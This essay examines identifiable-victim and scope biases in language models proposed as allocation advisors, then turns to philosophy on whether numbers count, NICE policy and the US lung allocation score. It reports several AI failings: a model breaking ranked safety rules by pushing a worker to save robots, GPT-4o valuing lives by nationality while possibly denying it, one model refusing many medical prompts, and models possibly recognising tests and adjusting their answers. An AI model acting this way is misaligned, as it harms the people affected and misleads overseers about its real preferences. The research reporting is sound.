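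The gifts also may not show what a model would advise. In every experiment after the first, the instructions told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would", so the results partly measure how well a model imitates people. The models may also have recognised the test, since the appeals come from a famous experiment and nearly all the models could describe the identifiable victim effect when asked. A model that recognises the test might reproduce the textbook result or adjust its answers to avoid it.

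### Tuned and untuned models

Raiyan's most important claim is that instruction tuning strengthens the identifiable victim effect. If so, the training that makes a model useful as an advisor would also make it favor a single touching case more strongly. The main evidence comes from the larger Llama 3 model, where the effect was 0.47 in the base version and 1.38 after tuning.

In dollars, the change is much smaller. The base model gave identified children 86 cents more than statistical victims, and the tuned model gave them 99 cents more. The ratio of the two gifts fell from 1.38 to 1.25. Cohen's d tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less, with a spread of about $0.72 instead of $1.83.

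On the other hand, the tuned model gave every identified child the $5 maximum and might have given more without the limit, so its true ratio may be higher than 1.25. Base and tuned models can also differ in their training data and other training steps, as Raiyan acknowledges. The comparison shows that tuning made this model's gifts larger and more uniform, but not that it raised the identification premium.

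### More victims, more detail, more distance

The seventh experiment varied the number of hungry children from one to three million. The average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of identifying details, because the single child had a name, Amara, and an age, while the appeal for 100,000 children gave only their number and country. If the number caused the whole drop, the scope exponent is about −0.02. If the details caused the whole drop, the number had no effect and the identification premium was about 1.4.

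Either way, the number of children explained only 6% of the variation in gifts, though it explained 33% for Llama 3 70B and none for Granite and Qwen3-235B. Some versions of the appeal made the number easier to picture, for example by comparing 100,000 children to a full football stadium. Those comparisons raised gifts somewhat for the two largest groups, but the decline remained.

A gift buys the same amount of food whether ten children are hungry or three million, so a model that always gave $3 would be behaving sensibly. Raiyan considers it rational for gifts to rise with the number of victims, but that would be right if a gift reached all of them, which it doesn't. Giving less as the number of victims rises is harder to defend, and is a form of psychophysical numbing.

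The eighth experiment adapted Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight. The models gave $3.33 to one child and $3.13 to eight when no identifying details were provided. When each child was fully described, the models gave $3.59 in both cases, which is an exponent of zero. Identification therefore raised gifts slightly more for the group than for the single child, the opposite of the singularity effect.

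This result is closer to a real failure to count, but the appeal omits the cost of treatment, which a careful donor would need to know. It says the children may die unless the clinic raises enough money. If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, a $5 gift does about as much good either way. Kogut and Ritov avoided this problem by setting the same total cost for saving one child or eight.

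The models also rated their own distress and sympathy. As in Kogut and Ritov's study, distress predicted gifts better than sympathy did, and Raiyan suggests that a simulated form of distress drives the models' generosity. But the models had to state the gift before the ratings. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the written ratings could not have influenced the gift, and the models may only have produced ratings that fit it.

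In the ninth experiment, Raiyan added details about one child step by step. Adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding gender, name and home town then lowered it to a low of $3.27, and a full life story brought it back up to $3.62. The models therefore didn't always give more when they had more detail about the child.

The added details did more than identify the victim. An age of seven also indicates that the victim is vulnerable, and Raiyan's main description of the experiment starts with "a person in need", so the first step may have changed the victim from an adult to a child. The full story adds that the girl weighs only 28 pounds, which is medical evidence. An advisor would be right to give more weight to a file that records severe malnutrition.

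The tenth experiment compared children in the United States, Moldova and Mali. Identified American children received $4.08 on average and identified Malian children $3.80 (d = 0.30). The gap was 8 cents for statistical victims. Raiyan attributes much of the difference to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American child and $2.76 to the Malian one.

This gap is more troubling because the child in greater need received less. The model descriptions of the children are meant to be equally severe, but the American girl weighs 35 pounds and the Malian girl, at the same age, weighs 28. People in the 2024 replication similarly gave less to children with Russian names.

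The tenth experiment also produced by far the largest identifiable victim effect in the series, with d between 0.99 and 1.26. This is a poor estimate of the identification premium because the appeals differed in other ways too. The identified child would be in danger of dying without treatment, while the statistical appeals described poverty rates and children with "serious, treatable illnesses". The prompt also asked for money towards "the medical treatment described below", although the statistical appeals described no particular treatment.

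### When the numbers are in the choice

An allocation advisor has to choose between people competing for the same resource, so tests that force a choice are closer to its job. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, including GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 26B. One dilemma was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that sends it towards one person instead. All ten models pulled the switch in over 90% of runs.

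The models behaved differently when saving the five required pushing a man in front of the trolley. Nine of the ten then chose to do nothing in more than half of the runs, even when instructed to prioritize minimizing human deaths. They were even less likely to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat or to kill a healthy patient for his organs. Each case set five lives against one, so the models were responding to how the one person would die.

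Refusing to push the man is not a mistake in counting, because many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Most allocation decisions involve no killing. A hospital that gives its last bed to one patient has failed to help another, which is morally closer to the switch than to the push. The switch result is therefore more relevant to an advisor, and it suggests that a stated number affects even small models' answers.

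In a less reassuring part of *CORDA*, Singh and colleagues gave the models ranked lists of rules and measured how often they followed them. Models had little trouble with rules such as avoiding direct physical harm. They differed most on the rule to minimise the number of humans harmed, which requires comparing the outcomes of different actions. In one case, Command-R 7B had instructions to protect humans before robots but chose to push a worker off a ledge to save four robots, on the grounds that the robots could rescue people later.

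Each model chose the wrong action by the list's standard both before and after seeing the list in 14% to 27% of cases. The average was highest for medical dilemmas, at 31%. GPT-OSS-20B also refused to answer 29% of the medical prompts. Singh and colleagues count a refusal as doing nothing, which is reasonable for an advisor too, because patients still live or die when it gives no answer.

The trolley result is weak evidence about scope sensitivity, because a model that values five lives only slightly more than one will still save the five. The switch case would reveal a model with an exponent of zero, but models with exponents of 0.1 and 1 would give the same answer. The case is also so well known that a model may have learned the usual answer from its training text.

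A test that varies the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is more informative. In the dilemmas from *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, described earlier, models responded to this ratio when the dilemmas were presented as text but often not when they were presented as images. Models also responded to it when they read captions of the images, so the extra detail in the captions was not enough to make them ignore the numbers.

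### Exchange rates between lives

Repeated choices can also show how much a model values one group of people relative to another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. They collected many such choices, with the options in both orders, and fitted a score to each outcome. In their statistical model, each score varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, and

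probability of preferring A to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the gap between the averages, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. The scores predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

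For lives, Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores often followed a logarithmic curve:

score of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 raises the score as much as going from 100 to 1,000. That resembles scope insensitivity, but it may only mean that 10 and 20 lives are as easy to tell apart as 100 and 200, because the scores come from how consistently a model prefers one outcome to another. A model with this curve could still choose the larger number every time.

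The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which their scores are equal. If both groups have the same slope a, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). If b₁ exceeds b₂ by 1.15, the rate is about 3 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.5. Weak sensitivity to numbers can therefore turn a moderate preference into an alarming exchange rate, just as a low scope exponent makes a small identification premium outweigh a large group.

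Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. They also found that it ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above both. They warn that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. If these rates carried over to a hospital or a benefits office, an AI advisor might rank people by nationality while denying it.

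The main objection is that a model could take the question to be about which piece of news would be better to hear, and the answer to that depends on what else the news implies about the world. The models were shown two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state they preferred. Nothing in the prompt indicated that choosing one group would let the other die.

One critic reran the experiment with prompts that stated who would be saved and who would die under each option. In this rerun, the exchange rate was about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording. The rate between atheist and Christian lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The paper's lead author replied that the prompts had deliberately asked about states of the world, and that the rates also moved much closer to one when a model could reason before answering.

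The critic is right about the size of the rates. An official who asks an advisor to choose between patients is asking who should get help, so the clearer wording better predicts what the advisor would do. But the preference for Japanese lives over American ones remained after the wording changed, and even a rate of 1.7 would be indefensible in a transplant programme.

Letting models reason first doesn't make their exchange rates stable either. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models reason before each choice, but embedded the choices in different writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The median shift in exchange rates between tasks was a factor of 2.47, though the broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same. A rate of 2 in one task could easily be 5 or 0.8 in another. The five models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the problem isn't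 limited to small or old models.

### Do the preferences affect behaviour?

A model that prefers one outcome in a survey may not act on that preference elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first measured each model's preferences over policies and over saving people of different religions and nationalities or animals of different species. They then gave the model a task, such as writing an essay, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best.

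The models did no better work for outcomes they preferred. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A plain instruction to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so the test could detect differences in effort. The models did write worse when a win would fund something harmful.

This is good evidence that the models don't pursue these preferences as goals whenever they can. It is much less reassuring about allocation, because an advisor's job is to choose between outcomes, which is very close to the task that revealed the preferences. A model could write equally good essays for both groups of patients and still rank one group lower.

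However, Zhou and Ackerman note that an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences did predict their advice on donations, though effects on the quality of their work were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money. An agency should therefore assume that a preference found in direct choices could affect a ranking, and test for that effect using its own case files.

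### Why a model can count in one task and not in another

In results so far, models save five people over one almost every time, yet give no more to eight sick children than to one. The simplest explanation is that choosing whom to save only requires knowing which number is larger, while deciding how much to give requires converting the number of children into a sum of money, and the appeal includes no guidance on how to do that.

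The formula from the first section shows that a single exponent can produce both results. With α at 0.02, five people are worth 5^0.02, or about 1.03 times as much as one. A model that always picks the more valuable option would save the five every time. But if it gave $3 for one person, it would give about $3.10 for five, which rounds to $3 if it answers in whole dollars. A model can therefore choose correctly in trolley problems and still be almost totally insensitive to scope.

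Comparing options may also change how a model responds. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that models' ratings of how sums of money would feel were far from proportional to the amounts when each sum came alone, but nearly proportional when all the sums came in one prompt. Giving to a single appeal resembles rating one sum alone, while choosing directly between options resembles rating the sums together. People also respond differently when they evaluate options together rather than separately, as the students did when they ranked the three medical treatments side by side.

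Stating the consequences may also help. A direct choice with numbers does this, while a charity appeal mostly describes suffering. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, most of the 22 models changed their answers more when the dilemma stated what an action would achieve than when it described suffering vividly. On average, people in the accompanying survey responded more to the vivid descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike most of the models, responded more to emotion and to personal relationships.

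But a model may favor an identified person over a larger group even when the options are presented side by side. When Raiyan's models divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund for millions of hungry people, they gave her $2.47 on average and the fund $1.28. The models were told to answer as a person would, which may explain the result. A small gift to the fund also may not help any more people than a small gift to one child. Still, the result gives agencies reason to doubt that a comparison table will remove the bias.

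Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Raiyan's experiments on newer versions of the models in the table. Zhou and Ackerman tested GPT-5.4 mini, and Marks and Vollberg tested Grok 4.3. Both models are newer than the versions Raiyan used, but neither study measured gifts to victims. Since the results differ so much between models, and even between temperatures, they are a poor basis for predicting what a newer model would do.

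A better test for an allocation advisor would be to ask it to choose between treating one identified patient and treating N statistical patients in equal need, and to raise N until its advice changed. This would measure the two biases together, in the kind of decision an agency makes. A model with an identification premium of 1.07 and an exponent of 1 would switch to the statistical patients at N = 2. With the same premium and an exponent of 0.02, it would not switch until N reached 30.

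## Whether numbers and identity should affect who gets help

An agency should remove a bias from an advisor only if the bias is an error. Choosing one identified patient unless the alternative would save at least 30 people looks plainly mistaken, but philosophers have defended views close to both of the tendencies behind it, discounting numbers and favoring identified people. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that nobody has a duty to save the larger group just because it is larger. Others think that a person in immediate danger has a stronger claim than people who each face a small risk.

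### The case against counting

Taurek imagines owning a drug that can save either one man who needs all of it or five others who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, because that gives each of them a 50% chance of living. He would do the same if the choice were between one stranger and fifty.

Taurek's main reason is that losses to different people don't add up to a loss that anyone suffers. If five people die, none of them loses more than David would. Taurek would carry five equally valuable objects out of a fire rather than one, because he would save more of what he values. But he cares about a person's death because of what it means to that person, so he doesn't add deaths together in the same way.

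Taurek also argues that David could keep the drug if it were his, without wronging the other five. He sees no reason why an owner who cares about David may not make the same choice. Many people would allow the owner to save a friend. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that they created a duty to save the five, liking David would be a weak excuse for ignoring it. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers, for example, could not give it to a friend.

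In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied to Taurek that David may put his life first because it is his own, but that someone who would lose nothing either way doesn't share this permission. Similarly, people can have a duty to save five strangers when they would lose nothing by it, but not when they would lose someone they love. Few will accept Taurek's further conclusion that an outsider may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life because the arm's owner could have made that choice.

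Parfit points out that people already add up losses within one life. Someone might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, meaning that they would suffer more in total. If fifty people have one headache each, they suffer about as much in total as one person who has all fifty, although no single person feels all of it. Parfit thinks equal concern requires saving the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

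Parfit's reply about permissions is the stronger of the two. Taurek could answer the other by accepting that fifty headaches involve more pain than one but denying that the total gives anyone a reason to act, because no single person suffers all of it.

### Breaking the tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding up losses, that numbers count. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out their argument with three patients. Alan needs all of a medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were ill, their claims would balance and a rescuer could save either. If the rescuer may still save either side once Christine falls ill too, her claim seems to have made no difference, which is unfair to her because her life matters as much as theirs. So her claim must break the tie, and the rescuer must save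 Bob and Christine.

A lottery weighted by numbers would also let Christine make a difference, since it would cut Alan's chance from one in two to one in three. Scanlon rejects it because Alan's claim was already given full weight when it cancelled Bob's, so Alan has no complaint if the rescuer then saves Bob and Christine without a draw. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods*, likewise pairs people off one against one and chooses the larger side because it has people left over.

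Doggett objects that Christine makes a difference even if the rescuer may save either side, because anyone who goes to help Bob must now help her as well. A duty to save the many doesn't let every extra person change the choice either. If a fourth patient, Diane, joined Bob and Christine, the rescuer would still have to save their side. Insisting that Christine must tip the choice is just asserting that numbers count. Scanlon himself later called his treatment of the problem the "least satisfactory" part of his book, in a remark quoted in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation* (Zhang, 2024).

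Tie-breaking also doesn't settle how much weight each additional person should get, which matters when dividing a budget. It favours saving two people over one, but so does any scope exponent above zero. The case for an exponent of 1 rests on Parfit's idea that each person counts for one, so the thousandth person's claim adds as much as the first person's. Taurek's view amounts to an exponent of 0. For equal and certain harms, none of these philosophers defends an exponent between 0 and 1, such as the 0.32 from the judgments of war deaths.

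### Whose drug is it?

The dispute matters less for public agencies, because Taurek treats public resources differently. He imagines a volcanic island with a crowd at the north end, a handful of people in the south, and a Coast Guard captain midway between them. The captain doesn't own the ship, so he must follow a policy that everyone with a claim on the ship could have accepted in advance. If they don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts, saving the larger group gives each of them the best chance. With six islanders, five of whom will end up in the north, that policy gives each a five-in-six chance of rescue, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

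This justification fails if people already know which group they belong to. Islanders who live in the south would get nothing from a policy of always going north first, and Taurek thinks they could reasonably insist on equal chances, a lower contribution or some other compensation. People born with a rare disease may be in a similar position. They pay into the health system like everyone else, but their treatments tend to be expensive because few patients share the cost of developing them. An agency that chooses treatments by lives saved per pound will therefore often refuse to fund theirs.

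Parfit answers the southerners that the majority should pay their share. He accepts that a coin toss would give the smaller group a chance, but thinks the extra deaths outweigh this and that the toss only moves bad luck from one person to another.

For most public budgets, then, even the leading opponent of counting would let an advisor save the greater number.

### When smaller harms add up

Deciding by numbers is harder when the harms differ in size. Many people would let one person die to prevent a very large number of cases of paraplegia, but not to spare any number of people a headache. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a principle that fits both judgments, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle, an agency adds up claims in proportion to their strength, but leaves out any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest one competing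 with it. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve someone's health, and the worse their health would be without it.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) tests whether a claim is too weak to count against a stronger one by imagining each person choosing between their own claim and a stranger's. A person may save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so paraplegia counts against death. Headaches don't count against death at all, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

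A Dutch advisory council proposed something similar in 2006, and Voorhoeve (2018) works through the figures in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*. The council scored the burden of a condition from 0 (no health problems) to 1 (death). It proposed paying up to €80,000 times that score for each year of full health gained, and nothing for conditions that scored below 0.1.

| What the money does | Burden | Healthy years gained | Maximum price per case | Cases needed to outweigh one life |
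|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a 20-year-old who then lives to 80 | 1 | 60 | €4.8 million | – |
| Prevents 60 years of paraplegia | 0.3 | 18 | €432,000 | 12 |
| Prevents ten years of impotence | 0.1 | 1 | €8,000 | 601 |
| Cures a fungal nail infection | below 0.1 | – | €0 | no number is enough |

The scheme counts the burden twice, once in the number of healthy years and once in the value it gives each year. A year of paraplegia therefore counts for 0.09 of a year lost to death instead of 0.3. Voorhoeve defends the general form of this scheme but not the cut-off at 0.1.

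In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and readers of a philosophy mailing list, 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% said that no number of either could. The respondents were self-selected and probably unusually interested in the question. A survey of 827 members of the American public found a similar pattern with a smaller gap in severity. When asked to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing others of a paralysed foot, 40% chose the ten no matter how many others they could cure instead, up to a million. Only 7% did so when the other condition was paraplegia.

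Kamm has at times set the threshold much higher, holding in one book that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death. In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve finds this absurd as guidance for a national health service, and he seems right.

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, objects that Voorhoeve's principle requires people to make circular choices. Suppose a moderate injury is serious enough to count against paraplegia but not against death. Then enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, enough moderate injuries outweigh those cases of paraplegia, and one death outweighs any number of moderate injuries. Comparing all three options at once breaks the circle, but then removing one option can reverse the choice between the other two. An advisor that followed Voorhoeve's principle faithfully could score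 badly on the ranking tests described earlier, which count circular choices as a fault.

### People at risk and people helped

All these arguments concern the number of people an option would help, which can be very different from the number in danger. If £1 million would save ten people with a disease, an advisor can ignore whether 100 people have it or 100,000, just as the students with the water plane should have ignored the size of the refugee camp.

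If another use of the £1 million would save 100 people, rating the two options about equally needs a justification. It might be that the harms to the 100 are too slight to count against a death, that the larger figure is much less reliable, or that the smaller group is like Taurek's southerners, who knew in advance that they would always lose. But a low scope exponent that a model has learned from how people give to charity does not justify the rating.

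The number of people at risk can still be useful evidence. In an outbreak, it helps predict how many more people will fall ill. It also determines each person's risk. If ten people will die, each person faces a 10% chance of death in a group of 100, but only 0.01% in a group of 100,000. Whether ten deaths matter more when the risk falls on fewer people is a question about identity, because an identified victim is often someone whose risk is close to 100%.

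### The rule of rescue

Jonsen (1986), an ethicist who had worked on assessments of medical technologies, compared them in *Bentham in a box* to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's attempt to decide what to do by calculation. According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* (März, Holm and Schlander, 2021), Jonsen noticed that officials would judge a treatment on efficiency if it improved a patient's life, but not if it kept the patient alive. He called the impulse behind this the rule of rescue. The term originally described how people behave, and the debate since then has been about whether they should act on that impulse.

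The standard example is Oregon's ranking of treatments by cost-effectiveness in the early 1990s, a few years after the state stopped paying for transplants. Surgery for appendicitis came out just below dental caps. David Hadorn, who analysed the public anger at the list, blamed the list's neglect of the rule of rescue. But that rule concerns identified people, and the list identified no one. The anger is better evidence that the public won't sacrifice lives to treat minor ailments, as Voorhoeve's principle would predict.

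The rule of rescue can be very expensive. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* (Sinclair, 2021) cites an estimate that a budget that buys 10 years of healthy life through kidney dialysis would buy 1,197 years through campaigns to stop people smoking.

#### Concentrated risk

Jenni and Loewenstein found that people care more when victims make up a large share of those at risk. They doubted that this should guide policy, because an official can choose almost any comparison group. Sinclair answers that the choice isn't arbitrary if the official uses everything known about each person. Suppose a vaccine will kill 1,000 of the 50,000 people who receive it. If nothing distinguishes them, each has a 2% risk. If a genetic marker shows that all the deaths will occur among 10,000 of them, those people have a 10% risk and the others have none.

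This makes concentrated risk measurable but doesn't show that it matters. Sinclair argues that it does because people at high risk can expect to die younger than everyone else, which gives them a stronger claim to extra years. He includes people whose high risk nobody has detected, since otherwise it would make sense to let a disease develop before treating it. On this view, being identified by a diagnosis doesn't strengthen a patient's claim.

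#### Each person's own prospects

Contractualists hold that a policy is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and they compare people's reasons for rejecting it one person at a time. Some, notably Johann Frick, judge each person's reasons by their prospects when the decision is made. Suppose the money needed to save a dying patient could instead remove a 1-in-500 risk of death from each of 1,000 people. Prevention would save two lives on average. But on this view the patient has by far the strongest claim, because the patient is certain to die without treatment and each of the others faces only a 1-in-500 risk.

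In *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, Verweij (2015) shows that the answer reverses if contractualists look at how things turn out. Two people will have died for lack of prevention, and each has as strong a complaint as the patient would have had. Scanlon lets numbers decide when complaints are equally strong, so prevention takes priority.

Supporters of rescue therefore need a reason to ignore outcomes. One proposed reason is that judging by outcomes would forbid ordinary activities such as air travel, since a crash will eventually kill somebody on the ground, and no traveller's inconvenience from not flying is as bad as that death. Verweij replies that this argument works only if we add up many people's small inconveniences, which contractualists refuse to do. Contractualists can say that most people gain overall from air travel, but they can't say this of someone too poor to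 fly.

Judging by prospects also makes the date of a decision too important. If an agency sets next year's treatment budget today, only people who are already ill have the stronger claim. Someone who will develop the same disease next month has a weaker claim, because today they are just one of many people with a small risk.

#### The worst off

Many people would give priority to whoever would otherwise be worst off, and a person who dies at 20 has had much less life than one who dies at 80. On this view, it can be better to give five more years to a 40-year-old than six to a 70-year-old. This may favour a young patient, but the unknown people whom prevention would save may be just as young, and would be just as badly off without it. Priority for the worst off therefore favours the identified patient only if the other victims are older or if it is combined with Frick's way of judging claims.

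It also doesn't explain why people would rescue old miners trapped underground. Sinclair suggests that people need time to settle their affairs, say goodbye and make sense of their lives. He would give nine extra weeks to patients who have just learned they will die in a month, rather than ten weeks to patients of the same age who have known for 20 years. But people who die in road accidents or of sudden heart attacks get no warning, so this argument can support prevention as well as rescue.

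#### What rescue expresses

In *The rule of rescue*, McKie and Richardson (2003) described the features of the rule, including the shock people feel when nobody attempts a rescue. They also argued that people benefit from believing they live in a caring society, and that seeing attempts to save lives reinforces this belief.

Of the four defences, only this one could justify giving weight to a photograph, because a rescue that nobody notices can't reassure the public. McKie and Richardson don't go that far, and ask why people who are lucky or manipulative enough to attract the media should have a special claim. Verweij adds that sympathy comes more easily for a nice-looking mother of two than for an unemployed patient with few friends to support their case. A society that rescued the appealing patient and let the other die would be expressing something worse than compassion. The other three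 defences rest on how large a person's risk is, how much life they would lose, and how little warning they have had, all of which an advisor could learn from an anonymous file.

### Does the rule belong in policy?

März and colleagues summarise two objections to using the rule for whole programmes. Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya argue that an agency that makes rules for many patients can't simply adopt the impulse to save a particular person, and that doing so would let emotion and irrationality into public budgeting. Orr and Wolff argue that to a policymaker all future patients are statistical, so there is nobody for the rule to favour. Sinclair lists Orr and Wolff among the writers who give identity some moral weight, so they seem to object more to using the rule for whole programmes than to the rule itself.

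Weyma Lübbe replies that policy decisions can't be separated from bedside decisions, because budgets determine in advance whom a doctor will be able to rescue. Sheehan (2007), in *Resources and the rule of rescue*, offers a qualified defence of the rule based on duties that people owe to particular others, as a parent does to a child. Officials in Ontario used the rule to overturn a refusal to fund treatment for Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited condition. Sheehan's defence works well for a doctor and her patient but less well for an official, who usually owes the same duty to the people who lose the money.

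Sinclair gives the example of funding panels in England, which have considered requests to pay for treatment that a patient would not normally get. Some panels let the patient attend. Suppose a panel approves a drug for one patient, and a week later the health service publishes a general policy that denies the drug to a clinically identical patient. Having met the first patient is not an acceptable reason for treating the two differently.

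### What NICE decided

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for. In 2006 most members of its Citizens Council, a panel drawn from the public, supported a rule of rescue for exceptional cases, but NICE did not adopt one. In its 2008 statement of principles, NICE acknowledged the impulse to rescue but said it must also consider present and future patients who are anonymous and may have nobody to argue for them.

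NICE was already under pressure to do more for dying patients. Sinclair describes how health officials in Stoke refused a patient the breast cancer drug Herceptin in 2005 and reversed their decision after the health secretary questioned it. In 2009 NICE began to accept higher prices for life-extending treatments for people expected to live less than two years. Sinclair objects that NICE measured the two years from the treatment decision and ignored how long patients had known they were dying.

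NICE replaced this premium in 2022 with a weight for severity. It can now count the health a treatment adds at 1.2 or 1.7 times its usual value, depending on how much future health people with the condition would otherwise lose compared with others of the same age and sex. At the higher weight, ten years of healthy life count as 17. Every patient with the condition gets the same weight, so NICE can favour the worst off without giving extra weight to patients because they are identifiable.

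### A test for an advisor

An advisor can sort the features of a case by whether anyone has a good argument for giving them weight. In public allocation, none of the positions above supports giving weight to these:

- a name, a photograph, or the length and style of a story, once the advisor has recorded any facts about need
- press coverage, or whether the official has met the person
- the total number at risk, if it affects neither anyone's own risk nor the number helped
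- whether a table gives the same benefit as a percentage or as a number of people.

Positions differ on the following features.

| Feature | Reason to give it weight | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| More people helped, with equal harms | Each person counts equally (Parfit) | The smaller group knew in advance that it would always lose (Taurek) |
| A great many minor harms against one death | Enough small benefits can exceed a large one (utilitarians) | Nobody could put their own minor harm before a stranger's life (Voorhoeve) |
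| High risk for one person against small risks for many | The person has the most to lose now (Frick) | The people who die without prevention lose as much (Verweij) |
| Youth | The young have had less life (Sinclair) | A year of healthy life is worth the same at any age |
| Little warning of death | People need time to prepare (Sinclair) | Extra weeks are worth the same to those who have had warning |
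| Already being a patient | Officials may owe duties to particular people (Sheehan) | Future patients have the same claim on a public budget |

To apply the test, an agency removes the features in the first list and runs the case again. If the advice changes, the advisor has made an error according to all of these views. The agency then changes the disputed features one at a time. If changing one of them alters the advice, the advice depends on a value judgment that someone with the authority to make it should have made openly.

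For Coby Howard, the first step would remove his name, the newspaper stories and the photograph in the official's office, leaving a seven-year-old who would die without a transplant and had a 20% to 50% chance of surviving with one. At those odds, the 34 transplants that Oregon gave up would have saved 7 to 17 people. If the programmes that replaced them prevented 30 deaths, an advisor could recommend the transplants only by taking a side on a disputed feature, such as concentrated risk. If the programmes prevented five, it could recommend the transplants simply because they would save more lives.

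## Organ allocation: scores, exceptions and publicity

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system in the United States, has used a points formula called the lung composite allocation score since March 2023 to rank patients for lungs from deceased donors. When a lung becomes available, software scores every medically suitable patient and lists them in order. The patient at the top gets the first offer, and if that patient's doctors decline it, the offer moves to the next patient.

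### How the lung score works

OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026, lists eight components of the score. The software rates the patient from 0 to 100% on each component, multiplies each rating by the component's weight and adds the results. The guide's examples include a 10-year-old child and a 69-year-old adult.

| Component | Weight | Child, 10 | Points | Adult, 69 | Points |
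|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 23.6 | 247 days | 1.80 | 200 days | 3.23 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 23.6 | 1,361 days | 17.60 | 1,270 days | 16.42 |
| Blood type | 4.7 | O | 4.72 | B | 2.11 |
| Donors ruled out by the patient's antibodies | 4.7 | 53% | 0.50 | 51% | 0.45 |
| Height | 4.7 | 141 cm | 0.99 | 195 cm | 0.86 |
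| Under 18 when listed | 18.9 | yes | 18.89 | no | 0 |
| Once donated an organ while alive | 4.7 | no | 0 | yes | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor's hospital, in nautical miles | 15.0 | 40 | 14.76 | 260 | 12.89 |
| Total | 100 | | 59.27 | | 40.69 |

The points for blood type, antibodies and height compensate patients who can use fewer donors. For patients aged 12 or over, the urgency rating follows a curve, where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant:

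rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A fall in d from 365 days to 200 adds only 3.2 points, but a further fall of the same size, to 35 days, adds almost 14. Even so, the adult in the table would overtake the child only if d fell to eight days or fewer. The child's lead comes almost entirely from the points for being under 18. (The two would rarely compete for the same lungs, because donors and recipients are usually within 20 cm of each other in height.)

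The formula has no input for a name, a photograph or a story, so a moving story earns a patient no more points than another patient with the same medical results. Survival estimates use facts such as the diagnosis, the amount of oxygen the patient needs and how far they can walk in six minutes. If some test results are missing, the software fills in a healthy person's value, which can make a patient look less ill than they are.

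Human preferences still shape the weights. The transplant physician Valapour describes how OPTN set some of them through revealed preference exercises, in which analysts infer people's values from their choices. Those preferences then affect every patient through the same published weights.

Stories can also influence changes to the formula. In November 2025 OPTN's board raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut all the others by about 6%, to reduce travel and the number of organs that go to patients out of order. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, transplant recipient William Simmons wrote that he had almost died waiting and that patients like him would die under the new weights. He also cited a letter in which patient groups said early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. The modelling could show how many people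 the change would harm, which his own experience can't. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights are in force.

### Asking for an exception

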